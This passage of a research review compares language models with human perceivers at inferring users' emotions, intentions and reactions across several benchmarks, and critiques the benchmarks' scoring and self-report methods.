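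| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (2026) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| PsyLLM (2025) | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| EmoLLaMA 13B (2024) | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Five of the six models named negative emotions more accurately than the observers did, including Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. None of the six was more accurate than the observers on positive emotions, and the models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration. For example, if someone writes about losing their job and mentions at the end that a friend has offered to help with their CV, a model could easily list the fear and anger but leave out the gratitude.

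The models' weakness with positive emotions depends partly on how the researchers averaged the scores. When they pooled the labels from all the stories instead of averaging story by story, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.54 on positive emotions and the observers scored 0.53. The best models' advantage with negative emotions is more certain, because it appeared under both methods.

PsyLLM had extra training on counselling dialogues and EmoLLaMA on emotion analysis, but neither was especially good at naming emotions. However, PsyLLM had the smallest error on a different task, rating how the storytellers had judged their situation.

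The models' smaller errors on intensity are weaker evidence of understanding. People use rating scales differently, so one observer's 6 may be another's 4. A perceiver who avoids extreme ratings will make fewer large errors than one who uses the whole scale, even if the first barely distinguishes between stories. Sun and colleagues also compared each model only with single observers, although their data would allow a comparison with the pooled judgement of the five who read each story.

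The way the researchers collected the stories may also have helped the models. A chatbot running on GPT-4o asked each participant questions and assembled the answers into a story, mostly in the participant's own words, which the participant then checked and corrected. The questions probably led people to include details they would have left out of a message to a friend. The researchers acknowledge that the chatbot may have added details of its own.

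### Knowing the reasons behind a feeling

Sun and colleagues also asked storytellers why they felt as they did. They drew on appraisal theory, the view that emotions come from how a person judges an event. If two travellers' luggage goes missing, one may blame the airline and get angry, while the other may blame herself for a badly written label and feel guilty. Storytellers explained how much the event mattered to them, how certain they were about what would happen, whether the event suited their goals, how much control they had and who was responsible. Then they rated 22 more specific judgements of the same kind.

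Models and observers wrote their own versions of these explanations from the story alone. Human raters assessed the explanations for 100 stories and found 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's consistent with the storyteller's, compared with 45% of the observers'. But when the raters had to choose the best answer, they picked the observers' and Claude's about equally often, at 15% each. The models wrote fuller explanations than the observers, which gave them more chances to match part of what the storyteller had said. The raters tended to prefer the observers' shorter answers when the storyteller's reasoning was fairly clear. Models had the most trouble inferring who was responsible, how much control the storyteller had and how certain the storyteller was.

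When given the storyteller's real explanation, all six models rated the storyteller's judgements more accurately, and most found more of the emotions across the whole set of stories. Their F1 for individual stories hardly changed, because they also added emotions that the storyteller had not ticked.

Most models got worse at naming emotions when they were given explanations they had written themselves. GPT-5.2's F1 for negative emotions fell by 0.10 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.06. The models tended to use exaggerated emotional language in these explanations, which may have misled them. These results suggest that developers could make a chatbot understand users less accurately by having it first write out what they are probably thinking.

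A further experiment used cases where a storyteller and an observer had judged the same event in opposite ways. The researchers replaced the storyteller's explanation with the observer's and checked whether the models' ratings moved in the same direction as the people's. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 adjusted well on most of the 22 judgements, while EmoLLaMA's ratings hardly changed. The stronger models can therefore use information about what sets a target apart, at least when it is stated outright, but they have more trouble inferring it.

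### Social media posts

Posts contain less explanation than these stories, and people and models both scored low on them. In a study by Li and colleagues, 123 participants labelled 729 of their own posts for emotions, and six strangers labelled each post. Three of the strangers shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models also labelled every post: GPT-4 Turbo (2023), and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (all 2024). The researchers then took a majority vote within each group, so an emotion counted if at least three of the five models chose it.

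| Perceivers | Precision | Recall | F1 | Typical kappa | F1 with seven broad emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Three similar people | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Three dissimilar people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The models had the highest F1 because they found more of the emotions that authors had ticked. The emotions they selected were correct no more often than those selected by people similar to the author. The models' lead was also smaller on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. People similar to the author did at least as well as the models on grief, sadness and curiosity.

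Voting probably reduced the number of emotions people found. Suppose an author ticks "excitement" and three strangers choose "excitement", "joy" and "pride". One stranger has matched the author exactly, but no emotion gets two votes, so the group's answer is blank. Models agree with each other more often, so they lose fewer labels this way. Individual strangers found 39% of the emotions if they were similar to the author and 35% if they were not, well above the recall of the group votes. However, their F1 scores were 0.30 and 0.28, almost the same as the groups'. The researchers averaged the individual scores differently, so the comparison is rough, but voting doesn't seem to explain why the models scored higher overall.

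Grouping the 28 labels into seven broad categories raised everyone's scores, but only to about 0.5, so many of the errors were more than confusions between similar emotions such as "joy" and "excitement". Li and colleagues read the posts and found that perceivers did very well when the author had stated the emotion, for example by writing "happy" or "thank you". Perceivers did badly when the emotion was less explicit, as in a post introducing a pet dove called Toki, which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Replies in Reddit discussions were also difficult, probably because perceivers could not see the other posts.

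Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of the labels had no reasonable connection with the post, mostly on posts where perceivers had done badly. They kept these labels because nobody else can say what an author felt. This was the right decision for a test based on self-reports, though some of the labels may be careless clicks.

The models almost never classified a post as unemotional. Authors labelled about 6% of their posts "neutral" (roughly 46 of the 729), compared with about 4% for the strangers' votes and 0.1%, or about one post, for the models' vote. This bias towards finding emotion could annoy chatbot users who only want practical help.

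### Chats with a chatbot

Of the four studies, only AttuneBench tested models on the targets' conversations with a chatbot. Lubrano and colleagues assigned each participant a topic, such as debt, siblings or breakups, to discuss for at least five exchanges. Participants could tag any turn with words from a list of 20 moods. Eleven models then read the 200 chats one turn at a time and predicted the tags.

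The table gives F1 for exact matches and a second score with partial credit for moods close to the correct one in pleasantness and intensity. The last column shows how well models predicted which of two replies the user had preferred. Guessing would score 0.50 on that task.

| Model | Mood, exact | Mood, partial credit | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 0.141 | 0.261 | 0.538 |
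| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 0.140 | 0.255 | 0.646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.138 | 0.250 | 0.637 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0.138 | 0.251 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.138 | 0.265 | 0.470 |
| MiMo v2 Pro (2026) | 0.138 | 0.263 | 0.598 |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 0.137 | 0.227 | 0.517 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 0.136 | 0.276 | 0.560 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 0.135 | 0.269 | 0.461 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.133 | 0.278 | 0.503 |
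| Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) | 0.106 | 0.257 | 0.450 |

Ten of the eleven models had almost identical scores for exact matches. Mistral Large, which was about two years older than GPT-5.5, scored only 0.004 lower. This score is probably too crude to detect progress since 2024 at reading moods in chats, because the list includes near-synonyms such as "scared" and "afraid", though models may also have made no progress. The differences between the models' exact-match scores were not statistically significant overall, and Lubrano and colleagues recommend interpreting them cautiously.

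When models chose the right mood, their ratings of its strength on a seven-point scale were off by 1.3 to 1.4 points on average. With partial credit, they scored lowest in chats that left the user in a more negative mood, averaging 0.20, compared with 0.29 in chats that left the user in a more positive one. Romantic relationships were the hardest topic.

In AttuneBench, models' partial-credit score for reading a user peaked in the middle third of the chat instead of rising steadily. By contrast, people in Marangoni and colleagues' experiment generally became more accurate as they saw more of a therapy client. But most AttuneBench chats were only five or six exchanges long, which may be too short for a model to learn much about a user.

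### Three people and seven chats

Lubrano and colleagues also had three people predict the tags in seven of the chats. They scored 0.168, 0.179 and 0.192 for exact matches, all higher than the best model's 0.141. The comparison is unfair for three reasons, so it doesn't show that people read moods in chats better than models do.

- The models' scores are averages over all 200 chats, while the people's are for seven. Lubrano and colleagues don't give the models' mood scores for those seven.
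- The seven users mostly had no mental health diagnosis, and the models also did better with such users on the partial-credit measure. The seven chats may therefore have been easier than average.
- The people saw the whole transcript, while the models had to predict each tag without seeing what came next.

For users' preferences, Lubrano and colleagues report scores for both people and models on the same seven chats, and the scores were close. The average model picked the reply the user preferred 54% of the time, and the three people did so 50%, 63% and 72% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about what the user would have wanted from a reply, the average model was right 80% of the time and the people 74%, 80% and 81%. The researchers also report a higher score for the best model in each chat, but nobody could have known beforehand which model that would be.

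The three people agreed with each other about the user's moods more often than they agreed with the user, much like the annotators in Labat and colleagues' study.

The pilot accidentally included a small test of self-reports. One of the three people had been the user in one of the seven chats, so he was predicting answers he had given himself weeks earlier. He got 81% of his own yes-or-no preferences right, compared with 73% of other people's, and his rating of how well the chatbot had met his needs differed from his original one. This is very weak evidence because it comes from one person and one chat, but it is an example of how unreliable self-reports can be.

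### Users with mental health diagnoses

In AttuneBench, all eleven models scored lower for users who reported a diagnosis such as anxiety, depression, autism or ADHD than for users without one. The average partial-credit score was 0.202 for users with a diagnosis and 0.310 for those without. This is the benchmark's most worrying result because, if it holds more widely, chatbots are worse at reading the moods of the people who may rely on them most for emotional support.

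Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the list of 20 moods doesn't fit how users with anxiety or depression express their feelings well. For example, it lacks "sad", which someone with depression might well want to use. Although the models did worse at inferring these users' moods, they were better at judging what the chatbot had done in chats with them, at 88% correct compared with 84% for users without a diagnosis.

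The drop may have little to do with diagnoses, however, because it comes from comparing only five people with six. The chats are also unevenly divided among participants. The published counts only add up if one participant supplied 50 of the 93 chats in the diagnosis group and two others supplied 78 of the 107 in the other group. If the participant with 50 chats tagged moods in an unusual way, that alone could produce most of the difference. All eleven models read the same chats, so their agreement does little to rule this out.

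A study with a few hundred people in each group could resolve this. It should let users describe their moods in their own words and check whether human perceivers show the same drop. If they do, the drop is more likely to come from how much these users reveal, or how the test records their feelings, than from a weakness specific to models.

### Telling the model who the target is

A chatbot might infer its users' feelings more accurately if it knew more about them. Three of the studies tested versions of this idea, and so far the gains are small.

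Li and colleagues added the age group, gender and race of each post's author to the models' instructions. This changed the models' F1 and precision by a statistically significant amount, but typical scores stayed the same. Being similar to the author helped human perceivers somewhat more. The median F1 per post was 0.29 for the votes of similar people and 0 for those of dissimilar people, so on at least half the posts the dissimilar group's vote matched none of the author's emotions. Sharing someone's background probably teaches people things that a model cannot get from three demographic labels. The advantage may not extend to chats, because Lubrano and colleagues found no consistent sign that their three annotators did better with users who resembled them. Sharing the user's gender had seemed to help a lot when there were two annotators, but the effect shrank when a third joined.

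Sun and colleagues also gave four of the models a short profile of each observer, including personality scores, to see whether the models could reproduce how observers disagreed about the same story. The profiles had unstable effects. The observers' own explanations of the story helped more consistently, but even with these, the models were poor at predicting where people would disagree.

Lubrano and colleagues gave models much richer profiles, with the user's mood before the chat and the results of questionnaires on personality, well-being, anxiety, depression and sleep. The overall score, which also covers tasks other than reading moods, did not improve for most models. But this test used only 25 chats, and the published changes compare the average for those chats with the average for all 200. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 1.1 points out of 100 and GPT-5.5 lost 0.9. Part of each change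 could be due to the 25 chats being easier or harder than the rest.

With the profiles, Claude Opus 4.7 also had an exact mood score of 0.194, the highest of any model in any version of the test. That may be a fluke, but it means the experiment can't rule out that profiles have a useful benefit for some models.

A plausible reason why profiles would help little is that knowing a user is generally anxious gives some indication of how they feel on most days, but doesn't explain why a particular message worries them. The storytellers' explanations in CAREBench were about the event itself and helped every model judge how the storyteller had seen it.

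### Reading a mood and choosing a reply

In AttuneBench, a model that reads moods well is apparently not necessarily good at predicting which reply the user wants. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best partial-credit score for moods but predicted preferred replies no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting replies but had a below-average partial-credit score for moods.

The same holds for individual chats. Across all combinations of models and chats, the correlation between the exact mood score and the preferred-reply score was 0.03, or -0.04 with partial credit for moods. When a chat left the user in a worse mood, models were least accurate at reading the mood but most accurate at predicting the preferred reply, perhaps because upset users have stronger opinions about what they want to hear. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in models consists of largely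 separate skills.

They may be right, but these correlations would be low even if the skills were closely related. A single chat contains few mood tags, so a model's mood score for that chat is mostly noise and cannot correlate strongly with another score. Comparing models has a similar problem, because ten of the eleven scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on exact moods, which leaves hardly any variation to relate to their other skills.

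The reply test may also measure something besides understanding. Users compared the chatbot's original reply, a second one written after it learned their preferences, and one they had written themselves. A model could do well by recognising which reply a person had written and guessing that the user liked their own version best. A model that favours polished, chatbot-like prose would do badly, however well it understood the user. GPT-5.4, Grok 4 and Qwen 2.5 all scored below 0.50, which is consistent with such a preference.

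It still makes sense to report the skills separately, because a single overall score can hide a failure in one of them. For example, a chatbot might correctly infer that someone is afraid of a medical result, then send a page of statistics when they wanted reassurance. The overall AttuneBench scores range only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100, although the models differ a great deal in how well they predict preferred replies.

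### Why models do better with stories and posts

The low scores in chats are probably due more to the material and the scoring than to the models. Weaker models can't be the cause, because the chat study included the newest models in the four studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while the models that outscored people on social media posts date from 2023 and 2024.

People telling a story usually explain what happened, who was involved and often how they felt, because their audience wasn't there. In *CAREBench*, a chatbot even prompted them for these details. The emotional intelligence tests that Schlegel and colleagues used are more explicit than such stories. Chat users have less reason to explain themselves, since they already know how they feel and are often more interested in the answer. Even in AttuneBench, the emotional topics probably made feelings easier to infer than a request for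 a packing list would.

The tests also differ in what people report. Storytellers report how they felt about an event as a whole, which is often fairly predictable from the event, whereas AttuneBench users tag shifts in mood from one message to the next. A model might correctly infer that someone is unhappy about their debts but have no way to detect that they became "irritable" in the third message and "determined" in the fourth.

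Models' tendency to see a lot of emotion also lowers their scores less in some tests than in others. F1 can be calculated as twice the number of correct labels, divided by the number of labels the model gave plus the number in the target. If a model always names four emotions and these include every emotion in the target, its F1 is 0.4 when the target has one emotion and about 0.86 when it has three.

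| Target's own labels | Correct labels among the model's four | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Two | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 |
| One | One | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |

The model scores higher on the first target, where it finds only half of the emotions, than on the second, where it finds the only one. *CAREBench* storytellers with negative feelings ticked 3.4 negative emotions on average, and those with positive feelings ticked 4.1 positive ones. About six in ten of the posts that their writers considered emotional had two or more labels. Tagging moods was optional for AttuneBench users, and it added work to a task that already took 30 to 90 minutes. The models found up to 25% of the tagged moods but had F1 scores of only about 14%, which suggests that they named many moods the users had not tagged.

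A missing tag, like a missing note in ThoughtTrace, could mean that the user had no mood to report or just didn't record it. A model that correctly infers an unrecorded mood therefore gets no credit. Asking users for a quick rating after every message would remove most of this problem.

These explanations imply that a model could understand chat users better than its AttuneBench score suggests. But optional tags and overlapping mood words would lower human scores too, so the explanations don't show that models understand users better than people do. To compare models with people, researchers would need to give both the same few hundred chats from a few hundred users, and let them read only up to the message in question. They should include the newest models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since the AttuneBench tests.

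## How accurately models infer users' intentions and reactions

In the largest test so far, leading models could partly infer why users had sent a message, but were worse at inferring what users privately thought of the answer. Nobody gave the same test to people, so it is unclear how much of the models' error is due to the difficulty of the task.

### Several goals behind one message

Intentions are harder to score than feelings, partly because one message can serve several goals. The packing-list user wants a list and to avoid forgetting their pills, and may also want to prove to their family that they can travel alone. The user could have all three goals, but if they write down only one, a perceiver who infers another gets no credit.

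The conversation may also lack the facts needed to identify the user's intention. Someone who types "photosynthesis" into a search engine might want a definition or a diagram. For *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (2013), Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues had 11 academics label the intent behind 605 of their own Google searches. None of the 33 searches for images contained a word such as "image" or "picture". Only two of the 90 searches for which the date mattered a lot contained a word about time.

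Four of the researchers then labelled the searches as outsiders. The table gives their average kappa with each other and with the searchers.

| What the label describes | Outsiders with each other | Outsiders with searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Whether location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Format wanted, such as text or images | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Whether the date matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
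| Whether the source's authority matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Information, a particular website or a transaction | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| How specific the results should be | 0.26 | 0.05 |

When judging whether the date mattered, the outsiders agreed with each other much more often than they were right. Chat messages are usually longer than search queries, so the intentions behind them should be easier to infer. But two readers can still make the same wrong assumption.

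Searchers' own labels may also be unreliable. *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (2012) asked searchers to classify a query they had just entered and got unsatisfactory results, apparently because people did not understand the categories. Letting users describe their intent in their own words avoids this problem.

*Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) addresses an easier question about intent, which is what a message does in a conversation, such as opening a new task, changing an existing one or correcting the chatbot's mistake. On 1,315 messages, a model's labels agreed with experts' labels with a kappa of 0.82 when the model could read the message, and 0.60 when it had to predict the type of message from the conversation so far. A model could correctly label the packing-list request as a new task without inferring anything about the pills.

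### What users wrote in ThoughtTrace

ThoughtTrace, the dataset of private notes that Jin and colleagues collected, contains 10,174 notes from 1,058 users and 2,155 conversations. Users wrote the notes during ten-minute everyday tasks. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and had to pass a short quiz on how to make the notes. Each used one of 20 models without knowing which. With about two conversations per person, the dataset largely avoids AttuneBench's problem of having many chats from a few people.

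One user asked for help preparing for a trip. Their private reason for asking showed that they were anxious because they had little experience of international travel. The chatbot sent a standard checklist. In their private reaction, the user called it generic and complained that it ignored the conference they were going to. Their next message asked for a structured breakdown without mentioning either complaint.

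Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the notes into types. About 37% of the reasons described the goal or motivation behind the task, 21% were about continuing it, 17% specified what the answer should contain or how it should look, and 13% gave personal circumstances or constraints. Of the reactions, 72% were entirely positive, 3% were positive with a small request, and 24% expressed dissatisfaction with the content, the presentation or the amount of material.

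### How the models scored

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote one sentence, from the user's point of view, about the user's reason or reaction. To infer a reason, they read the conversation up to and including the user's message. To infer a reaction, they also read the chatbot's answer and the user's next message, if there was one. An LLM judge then scored each inference against the user's note on a scale from 1 to 5.

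| Model | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

On this scale, 2 means a vague or incidental connection, 3 means the inference captures part of the note but not its core, and 4 means it captures most of the note. Even a completely wrong inference gets 1 point, so subtracting that point gives the models 48% of the available range for reasons ((2.93 − 1) ÷ 4) and 39% for reactions ((2.54 − 1) ÷ 4).

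These percentages can't be compared with the much lower 20% to 30% that people usually get on Ickes's scale. A model would get 25% here if every inference had only a vague connection with the note, whereas a judge using Ickes's scale would probably give most of those inferences 0. The material also differs, because Ickes's targets report passing thoughts from a recorded conversation, whereas these users explained why they had typed something. Jin and colleagues also didn't publish a baseline from mismatched notes.

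The closest thing to a baseline is GPT-5.4's rating, also from 1 to 5, of how fully users' own messages expressed their notes. For reasons, the messages averaged 3.22, higher than any model's inferences. The two ratings used different instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models may have added little to what users had already typed. For reactions, the user's next message averaged only 2.00, so the models' 2.54 probably reflects some inference.

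To stop models from scoring their own work, Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the inferences of Gemini and Claude, and had one of those two, chosen at random, judge each of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's lower scores could come from stricter judges. Gemini's lead of 0.47 on reactions is easier to trust, because Gemini and Claude had the same judge. The judges saw only the note and the inference, not the conversation. This kept them from rewarding an inference just because it suited the conversation, but it also made short notes hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues don't describe checking the judges against human raters.

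### Reasonable inferences with the lowest score

Jin and colleagues publish four inferences that scored 1 out of 5. In one conversation, a student was working out a schedule with the chatbot, then mentioned that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that the student wanted advice on handling the interruptions. But the student had written that they felt close to a solution, remembered this other big problem and shared it so that the advice would suit them better.

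Claude's inference was almost certainly also true, since few people tell a chatbot about interruptions without wanting help with them. The score reflects Claude's failure to name the reason the student wrote down, which is a less serious fault than misunderstanding the student.

In another conversation, a learner asked how to start a motorcycle, then what the switches did, and then "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 took "it" to mean knowledge of the switches. The learner's note was about avoiding arrest and accidents, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the learner was asking whether they needed a licence at all. Most human readers would probably have made the same mistake as GPT-5.4.

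A benchmark could handle such cases better by showing users the inferences afterwards and asking which were also true. People may agree with anything that sounds plausible, so the list should include inferences about other users who made similar requests. If users accept those nearly as often as the inferences about themselves, their agreement is little evidence that the inferences are correct.

### Why reactions are difficult

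The models scored lower on reactions even though they were usually given the user's next message, which can be misleading. For example, one user asked for a quick meal before going to the gym. The chatbot suggested a meal that needed a microwave, and the user replied that they didn't have one. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was partly dissatisfied, but the user was privately delighted by the detail and the nutritional figures.

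Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake. A user asked for a three-day workout plan and got one, along with pages of advice on food, cardio and recovery. The user then asked for a five-day diet, and Gemini inferred that they were satisfied with the plan. In fact, they were annoyed and had written privately that they never asked for nutrition advice. Someone reading only the conversation would have little reason to suspect this, because the user went on to ask for more nutrition advice.

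Users' reactions were entirely positive 72% of the time, so a perceiver could be right about their satisfaction that often by always writing "I like this answer because it is clear and detailed." Jin and colleagues don't report how that sentence would score. Researchers should include it as a baseline and report accuracy separately for dissatisfied users, whose reactions a chatbot most needs to detect.

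In a simpler test of reactions in AttuneBench, Lubrano and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each chat had suited them on a four-point scale, and models had to predict the rating. GPT-5.5 predicted the exact rating 46.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 45.5% and Mistral Large 24.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. When participants had given a lower rating, the models also had to identify what had felt wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was never right and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never was, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. Scores that close to zero are more likely to come from a problem with the answer format than from a complete inability to detect dissatisfaction.

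### The missing comparison with people

Jin and colleagues argue that thoughts are hard to infer because several reasons or reactions can fit the same conversation. That is probably right, but without human scores their test cannot show whether the task is hard or the models are weak. Lubrano and colleagues had three people infer users' goals, but for only seven chats.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on the published ThoughtTrace data. They would choose one message and its answer from each of 300 users, and have five strangers read each conversation up to that point. Each stranger would write one sentence about why the user sent the message and one about how the user reacted to the answer. They would follow the same instructions as the models and earn a bonus for accuracy. At about five minutes each, the 1,500 readings would take 125 hours. Judges would then score the inferences,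 along with some mismatched pairs, without knowing who had made each inference.

The strangers should know that the user was writing to a chatbot. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), people read messages addressed either to a person or to an AI and judged what the writer wanted. They were significantly more likely to expect the writer to want information or practical help when the message was for an AI. A stranger who imagines the packing-list user writing to a friend might infer that the user wanted reassurance, when the user never expected that from a chatbot.

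If the strangers score no higher than the models, even when researchers pool the strangers' answers, the conversations probably don't reveal much more about the users. If the pooled answers score clearly higher, the conversations contain clues that the models miss. The reaction test should be run both with and without the user's next message, because a chatbot has to choose its answer before it sees the user's reply. Newer models may have trained on the published notes, so a fair test of those models would need new conversations.

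### Models and designers

Models have matched people at inferring goals in a more structured test. In *Reading Users' Minds from What They Say*, Zhu, Chong and colleagues (2024) had 24 people write a comment about a product they had bought or planned to buy. Each person then described three levels of goal: what they wanted to achieve, the steps they had to take with the product, and what kind of person they wanted to be or how they wanted to live. They also rated how strongly 13 psychological needs, such as security and autonomy, applied to these goals.

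Twenty designers each read six comments and had to infer the same goals and ratings, as did OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 did at least about as well as the designers on everything, and better on some goals. GPT-3.5 inferred goals well but had trouble with the needs. Having the models first imagine the user's situation, or compare several lines of reasoning, did not improve their results overall.

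One user liked a portable charger because it was small and had a long battery life. At the broadest level, they reported wanting to stay connected and to feel safe knowing they could contact someone. A designer inferred a wish for security and for not getting caught with flat batteries, and GPT-4 inferred a wish to be always connected and reachable. The two inferences had nearly equal cosine similarity to the user's report, at 0.571 for the designer's and 0.586 for GPT-4's.

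The fixed categories made the task easier. Asking about three levels of goal reduces the problem of several true answers, because the perceiver knows which kind of goal the user will report. If ThoughtTrace had done this, the student with the interruptions might have reported both reasons, and Claude could have got credit for one of them. Users and designers also studied the same brochure about the 13 needs, so they described the needs in the same terms. Many of the written goals began with the same phrases, such as "I aim to", which may have raised everyone's similarity scores.

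The scoring of the needs is especially generous. Zhu and colleagues converted the ratings from 1–5 to 0–1 and calculated the cosine similarity between the user's 13 ratings and the perceiver's. Suppose a user gives six needs the top rating, four the middle rating and three the lowest. A perceiver who gives every need the middle rating knows nothing about this user, but would still score:

(6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ (√13 × √(6 × 1² + 4 × 0.5²)) = 8 ÷ 9.54 ≈ 0.84

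Subtracting the typical ratings first would remove most of this advantage. Neither designers nor models made significantly more accurate inferences from longer comments, which suggests that both relied heavily on prior knowledge of chargers, suitcases and vacuum cleaners. The designers were also a fairly undemanding baseline, since most were 25 or younger and nine of the 20 had little or no experience of user research. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could match young designers at a structured task, but weaker evidence that it understood individual users.

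### What most customers want

*ConsintBench* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tests only normative accuracy. It covers more than 1,400 products, with about 200 public comments on each. A model reads the discussion and writes a questionnaire about what consumers think, along with the answers. The benchmark then retrieves relevant comments, identifies the majority opinion and checks the model's answers against it.

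OpenAI's o3 did best of the 20 models, with 80% of its answers correct, while GPT-5 got 63%. But each model wrote its own questions, so a high score may partly reflect easier questions. The models' questions also covered few of the less obvious opinions. GPT-5's covered about 26% of the opinions on product features, weighted by popularity, but only 3% of the comparisons with competing products.

This benchmark is useful to a company that wants to know what most customers think of its speaker. It doesn't show whether a model can infer what a particular customer wants, because nobody asked customers individually and disagreement with the majority counts mostly as noise.

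### Goals that researchers choose

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty of self-reports by choosing the goals themselves. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) uses 500 planning puzzles of five types. In each, a simulated user has up to six goals for a robot but has stated only some of them. The model reads the stated goals, the plan the user expects the robot to follow, and descriptions of the world as it is and as the user believes it to be. It then has to list all the user's goals, and the answer counts as correct only if the list matches exactly.

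In the first experiment, no model asked a question before answering. That shows little about whether they would ask real users, because the researchers had instructed them to name the goals. In the second, the researchers told the models to ask questions and had a DeepSeek model that knew the goals answer them. The table gives the share of puzzles solved under the same instructions, both without questions and with DeepSeek's answers.

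| Puzzle | Gemma 4 26B, no questions | Gemma 4 26B, with answers | Qwen 3.5 27B, no questions | Qwen 3.5 27B, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Serving sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Exploring with rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Taking satellite images | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped a lot with the blocks but made Qwen less accurate on the other four types. The main reason may be that the models added goals the user didn't have. Qwen did this in 11% of its lists when it asked no questions and in 36% when it had answers. For Gemma, the figures were 17% and 33%. DeepSeek's answers sometimes contained errors, which would have made this worse.

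DeepSeek also often listed the user's goals outright. A model could then solve the puzzle by copying the list, so the test partly measured reading an answer rather than asking a good question. Gemma and Qwen are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might use the answers better. One clear advantage of the puzzles over ThoughtTrace is that a wrong list is definitely wrong, but no real person had the goals in the puzzles.

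### When a question is better than a guess

In an example from Sikes and Sreedharan, a user tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which leaves the user with overdraft fees. It should have first asked the user when and how to pay, which would have prevented the fees.

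But questions can also annoy users. A ThoughtTrace user asked how to manage anxiety, and the chatbot ended every reply with another question. The user noted privately, "It always ask me questions", and then asked the chatbot why it didn't offer solutions. A benchmark that gave credit for every question would raise that chatbot's score.

Asking a clarifying question should count as success when the user's possible intentions call for different answers, the user can say which one is right, and the expected benefit outweighs the nuisance. Suppose a correct inference earns 1 point, each question deducts 0.1 points, and users answer clearly nine times out of ten. If the user's answer is unclear, the model uses its best guess.

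| Chance that the best guess is right | Points for a wrong guess | Expected score from guessing | Expected score from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 95% | −3 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The model should ask in the first case and guess in the second. In the third, it is as confident as in the second, but it should still ask because a mistake would be so serious, as with the rent. The packing-list user is probably closest to the second case. A chatbot can put medication near the top of the list without inferring whether the user is worried about it, because the reminder does no harm if they aren't.

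The penalty for asking a question should come from users, who could report whether they would have preferred a question or an immediate answer. The instructions should also tell the model what the penalty is, although some models respond to penalties in unexpected ways. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), raising the penalty for help from 0 to 0.1 points should have made the small model Qwen3-4B ask 12.9 percentage points less often, but it asked 5 percentage points more often.

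### Scoring a model that asks

The model should write down its best inference before it asks the user anything. This first inference measures empathic accuracy, because the user's reply to a question would reveal part of what the model is supposed to infer. The model then chooses whether to ask a question and, if it does, makes a second inference after the reply. The question was worth asking if the second inference improves on the first by enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

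A benchmark should also record whether a question was needed and whether it was about the right thing, as *CLAIM* (2026) does. A chatbot that asks the user who wants a packing list which airline they are flying with may be right to ask something, but it has asked about the wrong missing detail. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has sensible criteria for judging individual questions. One of its prompts tells an LLM judge to prefer specific, answerable questions about something the conversation has not already settled.

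*Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) let models ask up to one, two or three questions before a search. All the models did better with two questions than with one, but only some improved further with three, and the ranking changed with the limit. Results for several limits would therefore be more informative than a single score.

Ideally, the user is available to answer questions. If not, another person or a model can answer from the user's notes, but should reveal only what the question asks for and say "I don't know" when the notes don't cover it. Otherwise, the benchmark repeats the problem with DeepSeek, and a vague question such as "What do you want?" gets the whole answer. Human perceivers need the same limit and the same source of answers.

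## Whether more accurate inference makes a model more helpful

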